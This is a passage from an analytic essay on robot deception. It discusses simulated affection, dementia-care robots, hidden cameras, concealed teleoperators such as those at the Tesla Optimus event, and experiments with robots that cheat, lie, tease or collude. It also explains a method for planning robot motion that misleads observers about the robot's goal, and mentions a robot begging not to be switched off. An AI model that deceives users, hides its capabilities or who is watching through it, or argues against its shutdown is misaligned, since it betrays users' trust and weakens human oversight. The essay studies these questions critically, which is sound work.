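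A user's behavior can show whether she is only playing along with a robot that seems to have feelings. If she answers its "I missed you" with "I missed you too" and goes to put the kettle on, she could easily be pretending. If she gives up her card club because the robot would be lonely without her, it is more likely that she falsely believes it has feelings. Even then we can't be certain, because people also change their plans for stories they know are fictional, as when they stay home to finish a novel.

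In Danaher's summary, critics assume that a display of emotion is honest only if a matching inner state lies behind it. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reject this assumption as an outdated division of mind from body. In their view, emotions help two or more parties coordinate their actions. A robot's droop or smile is "true" if it helps the person and the robot coordinate, whatever is going on inside the machine. People respond to such cues directly, without having to believe anything false.

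But a cue may still produce a false belief even if it doesn't require one. The woman may smile back at the robot without thinking, then conclude an hour later that it is fond of her. The account can also be criticized on its own terms. Suppose the robot's look of concern encourages her to describe a pain in her chest, and the robot then neither helps nor alerts anyone. The look has failed as coordination because it prompted her to act as if help would follow. A critic could call it misleading without mentioning the robot's inner life.

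### Is behaviour enough?

Danaher defends simulated feeling with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. The theory concerns what people are justified in believing when they decide how to treat a robot. It does not claim that feelings are nothing more than behaviour. Its argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so people have to infer them from behaviour.
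2. No other evidence, such as what a body is made of or whether it contains a brain, outweighs behaviour that is consistent and complete.
3. When it is unclear to whom people owe duties, it is better to include too many beings than too few.
4. If a robot consistently and completely behaves as if it cares, people are therefore justified in treating its care as genuine.

For the first step, Danaher notes that his partner cannot inspect his love for her and has to judge it by what he does. For the second, he compares a whimpering dog with a robot that whimpers just as consistently. The only reason he finds to believe the dog but not the robot is a preference for biological beings. He also points to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else. Nobody dismisses their feelings after seeing a scan, and he thinks nobody would even if the scan showed no brain at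 all, though that may be impossible.

The words "consistent" and "complete" rule out many cases. Painted eyes do not justify the belief that a robot can see, and someone who wants to know should check whether it can describe her clothes or follow her round the room. A robot that professes affection and then acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. If a robot shows some affection but does little else that a friend does, Danaher considers its affection incomplete rather than fake. The greeting is therefore deceptive only if the rest of the robot's behaviour contradicts it, not merely because it comes from a robot.

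The second step is the doubtful one, because Danaher considers biology and brains but says little about a third kind of evidence, how the robot came to behave as it does. A widow's tears are evidence of grief because grief is the best explanation of them. An actress may cry in the same way, but once the audience knows that the script calls for tears, they no longer show that she is sad, and nobody needs to examine her brain to know this. Similarly, if an engineer tells the woman that a sensor on the front door triggers the sentence "I'm glad to see you", she can fully explain the sentence without supposing that the robot is glad.

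Danaher could reply that human behaviour also has causes that do not mention feelings, such as evolution and the firing of nerve cells, and that learning about them does not make anyone doubt a friend's affection. This is fair about causes in general, but people have independent grounds for thinking that nerve cells and feelings go together, since each person has both, and they have no such grounds for a door sensor. Danaher could also say that a robot with one scripted greeting fails his test of completeness anyway. That answer works less well for a robot whose large language model learned from human writing how people express affection, because its behaviour could become rich and consistent while its training was still enough to explain it. Knowing how a robot works can remove the reason for thinking that it feels something, although it does not prove that the robot feels nothing.

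The third step, about caution, is sound advice on how to treat a being that might suffer, but it is less useful for deciding whether a robot is deceptive. Someone may refrain from kicking a robot in case it feels pain, yet have no good reason to believe that it loves them.

If Danaher is right about all four steps, the woman is justified in believing that the robot is fond of her, but her belief could still be false. Whether the robot has deceived her would then depend on the definition of deception. Under Danaher's definition, it has not, because its greeting fits the rest of its behaviour and breaks no norm. Under Sharkey and Sharkey's, it has deceived her if it feels nothing, because its behaviour led her to believe something untrue.

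Sparrow partly agrees with Danaher, saying that his own objection would no longer apply if robots acquired real personalities. But he and Linda Sparrow think this unlikely. Caring for someone includes taking her hand or crying with her, and they argue that these gestures have their meaning only between creatures that are frail and mortal.

### People with dementia

Most of the replies above assume that users can remember the robot is a machine, which someone with dementia may be unable to do. *Social Robots for People with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met physical social robots. The studies ranged from 2 to 138 participants and together used 21 robots, most of them animal-like, including the seal Paro and several robotic cats and dogs.

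Designers gave many of these robots signs of life. A Nao swayed slightly when silent, as if breathing, and a robot called Ryan said it was hungry. Others had a simulated heartbeat or rolled over to have their bellies tickled. People with dementia often took these signs to be real. One resident fed a robot cat puréed food. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy. Some people became distressed when a robot cat meowed and they could not give it what it seemed to want. One person screamed and went looking for a robot dog that staff had taken away for cleaning and a new battery.

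These cases give some support to Sharkey and Sharkey's fear that people will become anxious about their robots, though the review does not show how common such distress is. Other cases count against Sparrow's claim that real affection requires a delusion. One person put a robot cat to bed on the sofa every night and said how much she loved it, although she knew it was not real. Another said of a robot cat that the poor thing had two broken legs, but added that it was a good job it wasn't real.

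Many people's beliefs also changed from one moment to the next. In one care home, most residents understood that the cat was a machine, but they often changed their minds when it moved. A man in hospital sang to Paro that he loved it, and said while scratching its stomach, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." He may have been joking, which would fit the depiction account well, or he may have believed within the same minute both that Paro was a machine and that it was alive.

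Wang and colleagues propose a new definition of robot deception, based on a psychological theory that distinguishes two types of thinking. Type 1 is fast and automatic, and leads people to see a purring, furry thing as a cat. Type 2 is slow and reflective, and can help them realize that it isn't a cat because it has a battery compartment. Under this definition, a robot deceives people when they misread what it is through Type 1 thinking, and then either fail to correct the mistake through Type 2 thinking or use Type 2 thinking to justify it. People who knowingly play along are not deceived, even if their feelings are strong.

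Under this definition, Paro has not deceived the visitor who feels a pang when it whimpers but knows that it is a machine, because she has corrected her first impression. Sætra's notion of partial deception left this case open. The definition also means that the same robot can deceive a resident at one time and not at another, which matches what carers describe.

This account, however, covers only mistakes about the robot's own nature, so it excludes a robot's lie about a phone call. It also fits badly when a carer tells a resident that the robot is a real baby. If she thinks it over carefully and decides to believe the carer, her reflective thinking has not failed in any ordinary sense, because she was reasoning from false information.

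That situation is plausible. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. In four, they presented it plainly as a robot, in two they left unclear what it was, and in one the staff treated it like a human baby. During the sessions, facilitators in five studies kept up the illusion, for example by telling a man that Paro liked him, while those in eight studies explained what the robot was or stayed neutral. Part of the deception may therefore have come from people rather than the robots' design. Carers also tell kind lies to people with dementia when no robot is involved, for their own reasons.

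The evidence for the definition is also indirect. Wang and colleagues inferred people's thinking from their remarks and behaviour, mostly as reported by carers and researchers. A carer who watches a woman rock a robot may not be able to tell whether she believes it is a child or is enjoying a memory of holding one. In the studies that recorded severity, 59% of participants had mild dementia, so the reviewers know least about the people a robot is most likely to fool. Several studies did note that people with severe dementia tended to take the robots for real animals or people, while those with mild dementia saw toys or machines.

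### Levels of pretence

If pretended feeling is only sometimes harmless, designers need a way to decide how much of it a robot should use. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) offer a draft scale in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, based on which of three qualities a system is presented as having. Humanlikeness is a resemblance to people in looks, movement or speech. Agency means acting independently towards a goal. Selfhood adds a lasting identity and inner states such as emotions. Each quality builds on the one before, so a system cannot be presented as having a self without also being presented as humanlike and having agency.

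| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1, transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2, implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, with no correction of the user | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as learning or health |
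| 3, explicit | Selfhood as well | "I will miss you if you die" | Only where a life may depend on it |

The woman's robot is at Level 3 when it says it is glad to see her, and on this scale a company could not justify that merely by saying she likes it. Babel and colleagues also apply the scale to earlier experiments, including one in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. They place the robot at about Level 1 when it cited the count from its computer vision system, and near Level 3 when it said it would be happy if people used its guess. The second appeal had significantly more influence, so a designer who wants to persuade people has a motive to use appeals that are higher on the scale.

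The boundaries between the levels need refining. Level 3 includes claiming to have beliefs, yet the exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" is an example of Level 2. Babel and colleagues also define deception as deliberate, but they count humanlike design that misleads people unintentionally. The scale also fits animal robots awkwardly, although most of the robots in the dementia studies were animals. A robot cat that purrs suggests contentment without claiming to be like a person.

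A larger problem is that the scale measures what a system claims, not what its user believes. In one example, a vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, but drops to Level 1 if it adds that it is only joking and cannot love anything. That disclaimer may be enough for most adults, but the residents who knew their cat was a machine until it moved would need it repeated each time the cat moved.

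Babel and colleagues require informed consent at every level, from the user or a guardian, and want it to come from a conversation about the robot's methods and risks instead of a clause in a user agreement. When the user has dementia, a guardian will often agree to the pretence on behalf of the person who comes to believe it. With children, somebody eventually has to decide when and how to tell the child that the friendly tutor is not a person, a related problem they call the "Santa Claus AI".

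## What is wrong with a robot that hides what it can do or who controls it?

A robot can lead people to overestimate it by pretending to feel, but it can also lead them to underestimate it. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the earlier example of hidden state deception, in which a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

A camera inside a smoke alarm could record the same pictures, but a smoke alarm gives no sign of whether anyone is watching. When a robot turns away while a person undresses, she understands the gesture as she would from another person, as a sign that she isn't being watched. This leads her to drop a precaution she might otherwise have taken.

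Kaminski and colleagues expect home robots to cause privacy problems involving data, people's social relationships, and what they call boundary management, which is everyday control over who sees and hears what, for instance by shutting a door or lowering one's voice. A robot that averts its eyes but can still see interferes with this control because it makes a person think that a boundary is in place. They do not object to the gesture itself, and they look for technology that would help robots really avert their eyes. A shutter that closed over the lens whenever the head turned would make the gesture honest.

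### Dishonest anthropomorphism

"Honest anthropomorphism" is one of five design principles that Kaminski and colleagues propose for home robots. The other four, which would suit almost any connected device, are to collect little data, state its purpose, limit its use, and give people continuing feedback and a say. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed the idea of honest anthropomorphism in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), which classifies types of "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of human-like features to mislead people about what a robot is doing. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a conference report on an earlier draft of that paper, describes a household robot as a projection of its manufacturer into people's personal space.

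Danaher explains the psychology behind their argument. Human-like features automatically trigger social habits, including expectations about the other party's limits. People see only through their eyes, only in the direction they face and hardly at all in the dark, but a robot may have a second camera or see in infra-red. Because the response is automatic, a person may undress once the robot's head has drooped, even though she knows it is a machine.

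Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they may differ from humans. A robot could hardly announce every difference. In the invented example, the woman loses nothing by not knowing that her robot may do sums faster than any neighbour. She does need to know about an ability if the robot's appearance leads her to rule it out and knowing about it would change how she behaves in front of the robot. By that standard, the camera in its chest matters a great deal, as would a microphone that stayed on while the robot "slept".

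Danaher objects that the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" lumps pretended feelings together with concealed abilities. Sætra, as discussed earlier, denies that the two can be separated, but they call for different remedies. A robot can correct a false impression of affection by saying that it is a machine, but that would not inform the woman about the camera.

### Why concealment might be betrayal

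Isaac and Bridewell accept deception when its ulterior motive serves a greater good. Danaher first applies this rule to the robot with the averted eyes. A company gathering marketing data could hardly meet it. A government trying to predict a terrorist attack might meet it, though the usual objections to surveillance would still apply. But Danaher thinks a companion robot should face a stricter rule, because its concealment can amount to betrayal.

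The argument starts from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. In a thin relation, such as a purchase, two parties make a limited exchange and a contract sets most of what they owe each other. Thick relations, such as those between friends or family members, have no fixed term or single purpose. The parties feel they belong with each other, share memories and find meaning in their common history, and Margalit calls these bonds "glue". They also owe each other loyalty, so each must protect the other's interests and be able to trust the other not to work against them.

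Betrayal undoes what holds a relationship together by giving someone good reason to reconsider what the relationship meant. It typically involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair while still showing devotion to his wife.

Danaher then argues that a person's relation with a robot can be thick. Companies sell some robots as companions, friends or carers, and he thinks they should not escape the duties of those roles just because the product is a machine. A robot can also help create the glue by sharing moments with its user, laughing with her and helping her. But he accepts that some robots, such as a robot barista or a self-driving car, may never have more than a thin relation with their customers.

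If the relation is thick, a robot that conceals an ability in order to act against its user's interests breaks a duty of loyalty, which is harder for other moral considerations to override than a clause in a user agreement. Suppose the woman learns after two years that the care company has been receiving pictures of her every night. She has lost privacy, as she would have with a camera in the smoke alarm, but she also has to reconsider two years of greetings and small kindnesses. Danaher's argument explains this second loss, which a complaint about data protection would leave out.

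The company might reply that the robot owes its loyalty to its manufacturer. Danaher rejects this because the robot shares experiences with its user, which makes the manufacturer an outsider. He accepts that loyalty might sometimes require a robot to deceive other people on its user's behalf, as a father might cover up his son's vandalism. If a care home resident wanted to be left alone, a loyal robot might falsely tell a nurse that the resident had eaten lunch. Danaher's theory does not say when the resident's health should come before her wishes.

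### Does the argument need a real friendship?

Danaher admits that his position is ironic, because he can call concealment a betrayal of a thick relation only if the robot's displays of affection are not themselves deceptive. If they are deceptive, as Turkle thinks, the relation was fake from the start, and Danaher says critics like her cannot easily explain the special harm of betrayal. Margalit suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations.

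The critics have a better answer than Danaher allows. He describes a common form of betrayal in which one person uses false signals to convince another that their relation is thick. A man who marries a widow for her savings and never cared for her surely betrays her, even though he had no friendship to dissolve. She trusted him because he had given her reason to. A critic can likewise say that the care company won the woman's trust with a show of affection and then used that trust to film her. On this view the company is the betrayer and the robot is its instrument, which also fits Sætra's claim that only people can be responsible for deception.

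A further difficulty is that a robot that secretly films its user fails Danaher's test of genuine affection, which suggests there was never a friendship to betray. Danaher could reply that an unfaithful husband may have loved his wife before the affair. That reply works for a robot that began filming only after a software update, but hardly for one that filmed from its first day.

The law already recognises duties of loyalty that require no affection, such as those a lawyer owes to a client, a trustee to a beneficiary and a director to a company. Danaher considers extending these fiduciary relationships to robots, or to the people who make and control them. But he notes that the existing categories cover only a narrow range of professional relationships, so lawmakers would have to widen them, and that relying on them would overlook the benefits of welcoming robots into thick relations.

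Neither reservation is strong. His own proposal would also need new rules to bind companies, and a duty to act in someone's interests does not prevent friendship, since a family doctor may also be a friend. A fiduciary duty would protect the woman better in one respect, because it would apply from the robot's first night in her flat, before they had any shared history, and would cover a cleaning robot that she never grew fond of. The idea of betrayal still helps describe what she suffers when she finds out, but the company's duty does not have to depend on it.

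Danaher also considers whether people hold robots to a lower standard of loyalty. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people expect robots, more than humans, to choose the action with the best overall result. Danaher replies that the experiments used "trolley" dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and that none involved a companion robot and its owner. What people expect from robots also does not determine what companies owe people. People have disapproved of secret recording when researchers asked about it specifically.

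### Robots with hidden operators

A robot may also conceal a human operator, which can give onlookers two false beliefs at once. They think the robot is acting on its own, so they credit it with an ability it lacks. They may also think that only a machine is watching them. An investor at a demonstration will care more about the missing ability, while someone with a robot in her bedroom will care more about being watched by a person.

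Tesla showed its humanoid robot Optimus to investors, analysts and fans at a film studio in California on 10 October 2024. The robots poured drinks, chatted and played rock, paper, scissors. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told the crowd that the robots would walk among them and that Optimus could babysit, mow the lawn or do "whatever you can think of". He did not mention any operators. Employees elsewhere were overseeing many of the conversations and games, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). They said that the robots walked by themselves using AI, but that Musk had asked for them only about three weeks earlier, too late to get the rest of the software ready. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla's robo-taxi unveil*, goes further and reports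 that humans in special suits both voiced and moved the robots.

When a guest asked, at least one operator admitted through the robot, "Today I'm assisted by a human." Others at the event were not told. Gene Munster, an investment firm manager, later said he had been "fooled". Tesla did not respond to either outlet's questions. Several days later, the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). Tesla also released a video that presented the robot as exploring unfamiliar spaces autonomously, which The Star's *Musk counters Tesla bot blowback with video asserting progress* (2024) treats as a reply to the criticism.

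Kovac's "of course" suggests that the audience should have known, but the evening was meant to show what Tesla's machines could do, and a professional investor drew the wrong conclusion. None of the reports quotes Musk telling the crowd that the robots were working alone, so this was probably not a lie. But withholding the fact that people were controlling them sustained a false belief, which counts as deception in the sense used here. One of Tesla's defenders argued that moving a remote-controlled robot safely through a crowd was impressive engineering. It may well have been, but building a robot that can hold a conversation is a different achievement.

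The episode also made later demonstrations harder to believe. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. People online guessed that a remote operator had been taking off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that the cause was unknown and that Tesla did not immediately comment. Two months earlier, Musk had said that the movements in a video of Optimus practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated". He may have been right, but viewers could not check.

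In June 2026 the robotics software company Qualia posted a video of what appeared to be a humanoid robot walking into a kitchen and washing dishes. Mediafax's *O companie a prezentat un robot umanoid care spală vase* identifies the dishwasher as a person in disguise. In the caption, the company said that it trained models to make a robot work at a real manual task, not just in a demonstration. After viewers argued about whether the robot was real, the founder admitted that it was not and said that Qualia built training infrastructure, not hardware. The admission corrected the false belief only for people who saw it.

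Staging can hide human labour even when the robot is real. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay on robot demonstrations, describes operators working behind the stage, out of the crowd's sight. It also describes a robot race where four engineers worked around one team's humanoid, two supporting a frame that would catch it if it fell and two steering it. Spectators at the race could see this help, but a close-up of the robot crossing the line would leave it out.

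### When the company tells the owner

The American company 1X sells its humanoid robot NEO for $20,000 and is open about using human operators. In an early press test, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. NEO is meant to do simple chores alone. For anything harder, the owner can schedule a session with an employee, and must approve the connection by voice or phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the employee is connected.

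During a session, the employee can see and hear the home through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. The sessions also provide training data for 1X's AI. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company says that it does not sell the data or use it to build customer profiles, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* that remote operation will never disappear.

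An owner who has read all this and booked the session knows that a person is controlling the robot. A visiting friend, who did not agree to anything, may not realise this and may take the coloured rings for decoration. The owner's consent also does not help a person with dementia who lives in the same house and thinks she is alone with a machine.

Tau Robotics, which began offering robot cleaners to some San Francisco households in 2026 for $30 an hour, is similarly open about its human technicians. They supervise the robots through virtual-reality goggles and step in when one gets stuck. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the Berkeley engineer Ken Goldberg warns that the cameras could capture receipts and bills. Asked about security, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said the company had "full control" over the data it collects. His answer offers some reassurance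 about outsiders, but leaves unclear what Tau's own staff may look at and how long the company keeps the videos it uses for training.

### Wizard of Oz experiments

Researchers also hide the people who operate robots. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, participants interact with a robot they believe is autonomous, while a hidden experimenter, the "wizard", watches and makes it speak and move, often by choosing from a prepared list of phrases and gestures. The method lets researchers study how people would respond to a robot before anyone has written the software to run it. A script also helps them treat every participant nearly the same way. Horstmann and colleagues used this method when their Nao robot begged people not to switch it off.

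Hiding what a robot can do or who controls it is deception by almost any definition. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits it in research only if the study's expected value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when participation ends, and must let participants withdraw their data. At many institutions, an ethics committee must also approve the study beforehand.

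These safeguards distinguish laboratory studies from Tesla's party. Participants know that they have joined a study, someone with no stake in the result has usually reviewed the plan, and the researchers are obliged to tell participants the truth at the end. That explanation has to cover who was listening as well as what the robot can do. If a participant told the robot about her divorce because she thought no one was listening, she needs to be told that a stranger heard her, while she can still ask the researchers to delete the recording. An explanation afterwards may not correct the false belief of a young child or a person with dementia, which is a reason to look harder for a method that doesn't deceive them.

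The Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person (the "wizard") controls the robot, can mislead readers as well as participants. Such a robot understands speech as well as a human does, so people's reactions to it may not carry over to a robot that mishears them. In 2012 the roboticist Laurel Riek proposed guidelines for reporting what the wizard controlled, what training the wizard had and how researchers handled the wizard's mistakes.

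## How do people respond when a robot deceives them?

Researchers have run few experiments on whether people feel betrayed when a robot deceives them, enjoy the trick or never notice it. Esposito and colleagues searched two large databases for studies in which a robot deliberately deceived participants, and their review covers 16, published between 2010 and 2023. These had 2,663 participants in all, but 1,565 of them were in a single study, and the smallest studies had 14 each. Esposito and colleagues did not pool the results into one estimate through a meta-analysis because the researchers had measured such different things, from trust and amusement to the number of times people repeated an exercise.

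Deceptive robots often made games more fun and sometimes got people to do more, but trust fell in most of the studies that measured it. Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low to moderate. The experiments also repeatedly show that people react differently when they think a robot tricked them on purpose than when they think it made a mistake, a difference that an average would have hidden.

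### Cheating at games

In 2010 Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale had students play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a child-like humanoid robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. The robot played fairly with one group. With a second group, it announced that it had won three rounds that it had lost or tied. With a third group, it made the same false announcements but also changed its hand to the winning symbol after seeing the player's.

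Hart, one of the experimenters, reports in the lecture slides *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that the fair game bored people. Players took the false announcements for a malfunction, but when the robot changed its hand, they saw it as cheating and thought the robot had more of a will of its own. According to Esposito and colleagues, people who had seen the hand change also used more active verbs, describing a robot that wanted to win and acted on it. They found this robot engaging but judged its character more harshly.

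The robot's claim to have won was equally false in both cheating groups, so the falsehood alone does not explain the players' reaction. A wrong announcement could be an honest mistake, since robots often misread what is in front of them, but a hand that changes at just the right moment is hard to explain except as a trick. A company whose robot tells scripted lies may therefore escape blame, as its customers will mistake the lies for faults.

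People may not notice a robot's lies. Vázquez and colleagues (2011), in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, used a robot to announce the winner of each round in a game of quick reactions. When several players responded at nearly the same time, the robot sometimes gave the round to whoever had lost most often. The 24 students who played struggled to tell this from honest refereeing. Those who had the honest referee first grew more suspicious when it began to lie, but those who had the deceptive referee first showed no matching drop in suspicion when it became honest.

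When the experimenters revealed the trick, some players liked the idea, especially those who thought their own reactions were slow, but others found it unfair. Learning about the lies did not make the players less willing to play again. They were more accepting of lies from this robot than from robots in general, perhaps because they had just seen how little was at stake.

### Movement that suggests the wrong goal

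A robot can also mislead people by the way it moves. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, worked out how a robot could plan a movement that makes an onlooker expect it to go somewhere other than its real goal. This is the reverse of the legible movement described earlier, which shows the robot's goal as soon as possible.

Their method starts with a model of the observer. People expect a robot to move efficiently, so they think a goal is likely if the movement so far would make sense as part of an efficient route to it. The model measures inefficiency as a cost, calculated by adding up the robot's squared speed over the path. The observer's estimate for each possible goal is then:

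P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−[cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal]) ÷ exp(−[lowest cost from the start to the goal])

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The model scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

Suppose a robot wants the right-hand bottle of two, and reaching either from the start would take 10 units of effort. It uses 4 units moving left, to a point from which the left bottle would take another 6 and the right bottle another 9. The total for the left bottle is still 10 units, while the total for the right bottle has risen to 13. If both bottles seemed equally likely at first, the observer now favours the left one by e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1.

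To deceive the observer, the robot looks for the path that minimizes the estimated probability of its real goal, summed over the whole movement. Its software starts with the direct route and adjusts it in small steps to reduce this total, while keeping the movement smooth and clear of obstacles. With only two possible goals, this is the same as making the wrong one look as likely as possible.

The resulting path is exaggerated, with the arm swinging farther left than a straight line to the left bottle and only later moving across to the right. This detour doesn't make the model's observer suspicious, because the inefficiency of the path so far is the same whichever bottle the robot wants and cancels out when the observer compares them. Real people may be more suspicious than the model's observer. When Dragan and colleagues asked six people to make deceptive reaches with their own arms, one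 avoided exaggerating because an opponent in a game would suspect a trick.

In an online test with 234 viewers, a dot that followed the model's exaggerated path misled far more of them about its goal than one that took the direct route, although many recognised the real goal near the end. In a test of three strategies with another 313 viewers, exaggeration worked best, followed by a path that kept both goals equally likely, and then by one that switched back and forth between them. The method also worked with a robot arm reaching for bottles. Some viewers explained away what they saw, and one suggested that the arm had jerked left to get into position for moving right.

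Twelve people then played against the arm in person. They had to guess which bottle it was reaching for and grab that bottle first. After two practice rounds of direct movement, the robot made a deceptive reach. Seven players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Three others thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand.

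After the trick, players rated the robot as a better opponent but trusted it less. They also found it more engaging, though this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The loss of trust seemed larger among players who thought the robot had meant to deceive them, but the groups had only seven and five people, so the evidence for this difference is weak. One player who saw the trick as deliberate trusted the robot as much as before because it had not broken any rules. Others said they now knew it could trick them.

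Exaggeration also becomes less effective with repetition. In the final study, 51 people predicted the goal of a moving dot in each of six rounds and saw after each whether they had been right. The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round, but by the sixth many had learned to expect the opposite of what it suggested. A robot that deceived them in the first round and then mixed honest and deceptive movements at random fooled people for longer, because its honest movements gave them a reason to keep believing it. This is worrying outside games, since a robot that is usually truthful is more likely to get away with an occasional lie.

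### Teasing and betrayal

People expect some trickery in games, so these results may not apply to ordinary tasks such as handing someone an object. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) tested playful deception in a handover. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and whisking it away several times before handing it over. The researchers programmed a robot arm to do five similar tricks with an imitation cone, such as bouncing it from side to side or twisting it away from an approaching hand.

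The analysis covered 90 people, each of whom received the cone once directly and once after the tricks, in random order. Nobody had told them to expect deception. They rated the teasing robot as more deceptive, but also as more pleasant, challenging and engaging, and slightly more competent. They also rated it as less reliable, transparent, ethical and benevolent, and felt less safe with it. The falls in reliability and perceived safety were among the largest effects. Participants felt less competent themselves after the tricks.

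Three groups each saw a short, medium or long version of the tricks, and their ratings of the teasing robot did not differ significantly. People who saw the long version said they would pay an average of $9.87 for ice cream from the teasing robot and $4.59 from the direct one. The other two groups showed no such difference, so this is weak evidence that people would pay more for prolonged teasing.

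Kim and colleagues conclude that playful deception trades trust and safety for enjoyment. However, the two handovers also differed in movement, because the teasing robot swung a 55-centimetre rod quickly around people's hands. That could make people feel unsafe even if the robot announced every movement in advance. To separate the effects of deception and movement, researchers would need to test a robot that moves just as quickly without misleading anyone.

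It is also unclear how long anyone held a false belief. A person is probably fooled the first time the cone darts away, but by the fourth time she may understand the game and be enjoying it, which Sætra would not count as deception. The fall in trust suggests that understanding the game did not make people see the robot as dependable, although it always offered them the cone in the end.

People reacted much more angrily to a pair of robots resembling desk lamps. In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), 48 people, mostly students in their twenties, bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. Neither robot could speak. One, the "Dealer", appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participants, while the other, the "Advisor", pressed a button to recommend a card.

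The Advisor was right in the first nine rounds. The last round was double or nothing, and for half the participants its advice was wrong, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the same celebratory movement. For the other half, the advice was right again.

Of the 24 people who received the false tip, 18 talked in interviews about what the robots had intended. Sixteen of them thought the robots had worked together to cheat them, and two thought the Advisor had made a mistake. One woman said the Advisor had "back-stabbed" her. In questionnaires, the people who received the false tip rated the Advisor as less competent and less warm than the other group did, though the difference in warmth was borderline. They also expressed more negative attitudes towards robots in general, although the two groups had not differed before the experiment.

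Danaher uses "betrayal" for what a companion robot does to an owner after a long shared history, but these participants used the word after ten rounds with a lamp. Their anger shows that feeling betrayed is poor evidence of a close relationship. It does not refute Danaher's theory, which concerns what a robot's owner is entitled to expect.

The experiment cannot show how much of the anger came from deception, because the group that received the false tip also lost everything on the last round, which is annoying even without deception. The experiment had no third group in which the Advisor gave the same wrong tip and then drooped in disappointment, as it did in other rounds when the player lost. Such a group would have shown whether people resented the bad advice or the celebration. Heimann Saadon and colleagues also measured attitudes immediately afterwards, and acknowledge that the effect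 may be temporary.

### Deception meant to help

Shim and Arkin tested whether false encouragement could help older people. Their 34 participants, aged 69 on average, sorted pills into weekly organisers while doing a memory task. They heard a recorded list of letters and had to name the third letter from the end. After each answer, either a small Nao robot made a happy or disappointed gesture, or a screen turned green or red. Every participant received both kinds of feedback.

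Half the participants always received honest feedback. For the other half, the robot or screen began to treat wrong answers as right once a person had made more than two mistakes. The robot gave this false encouragement about twice per person on average.

The robot's false feedback did not improve people's performance. Those who received it answered 5.3 of the ten questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for those who received honest feedback, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. But the people given false feedback reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. The result for frustration was the weakest and was only just statistically significant.

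Shim and Arkin see the lower effort as a benefit, a sign that people were more engaged and felt they finished quickly. It could also mean that people who thought they were doing well stopped trying so hard, which would be a drawback in rehabilitation, where effort is often the point of the exercise. The experiment also gave false feedback only about the letters, not about the pills, which were the more dangerous task. If the robot in the invented example falsely told the woman that she had sorted her tablets correctly, her lower frustration would not make up for the danger of the mistake.

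The robot's body may make encouragement, true or false, more persuasive. Participants rated the robot's feedback as more helpful and trustworthy than the screen's, and one mentioned wanting to please the robot. The experimenters deceived participants too, telling them that payment would depend on performance and then paying everyone the maximum.

Pretended feelings had a clearer effect on behaviour in a 2021 study by Katie Winkle and colleagues, included in Esposito and colleagues' review. A robot that said it was excited to work with people, or claimed to share their preferences about exercise, got them to do more voluntary repetitions than a robot that made no social conversation. Most participants thought the robot was either not deceptive or acceptably deceptive. Those who called it honest usually said this was because it was a machine. They may have been playing along, as Clark and Fischer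 would predict, but they still exercised more, so a pretence can influence people who see through it.

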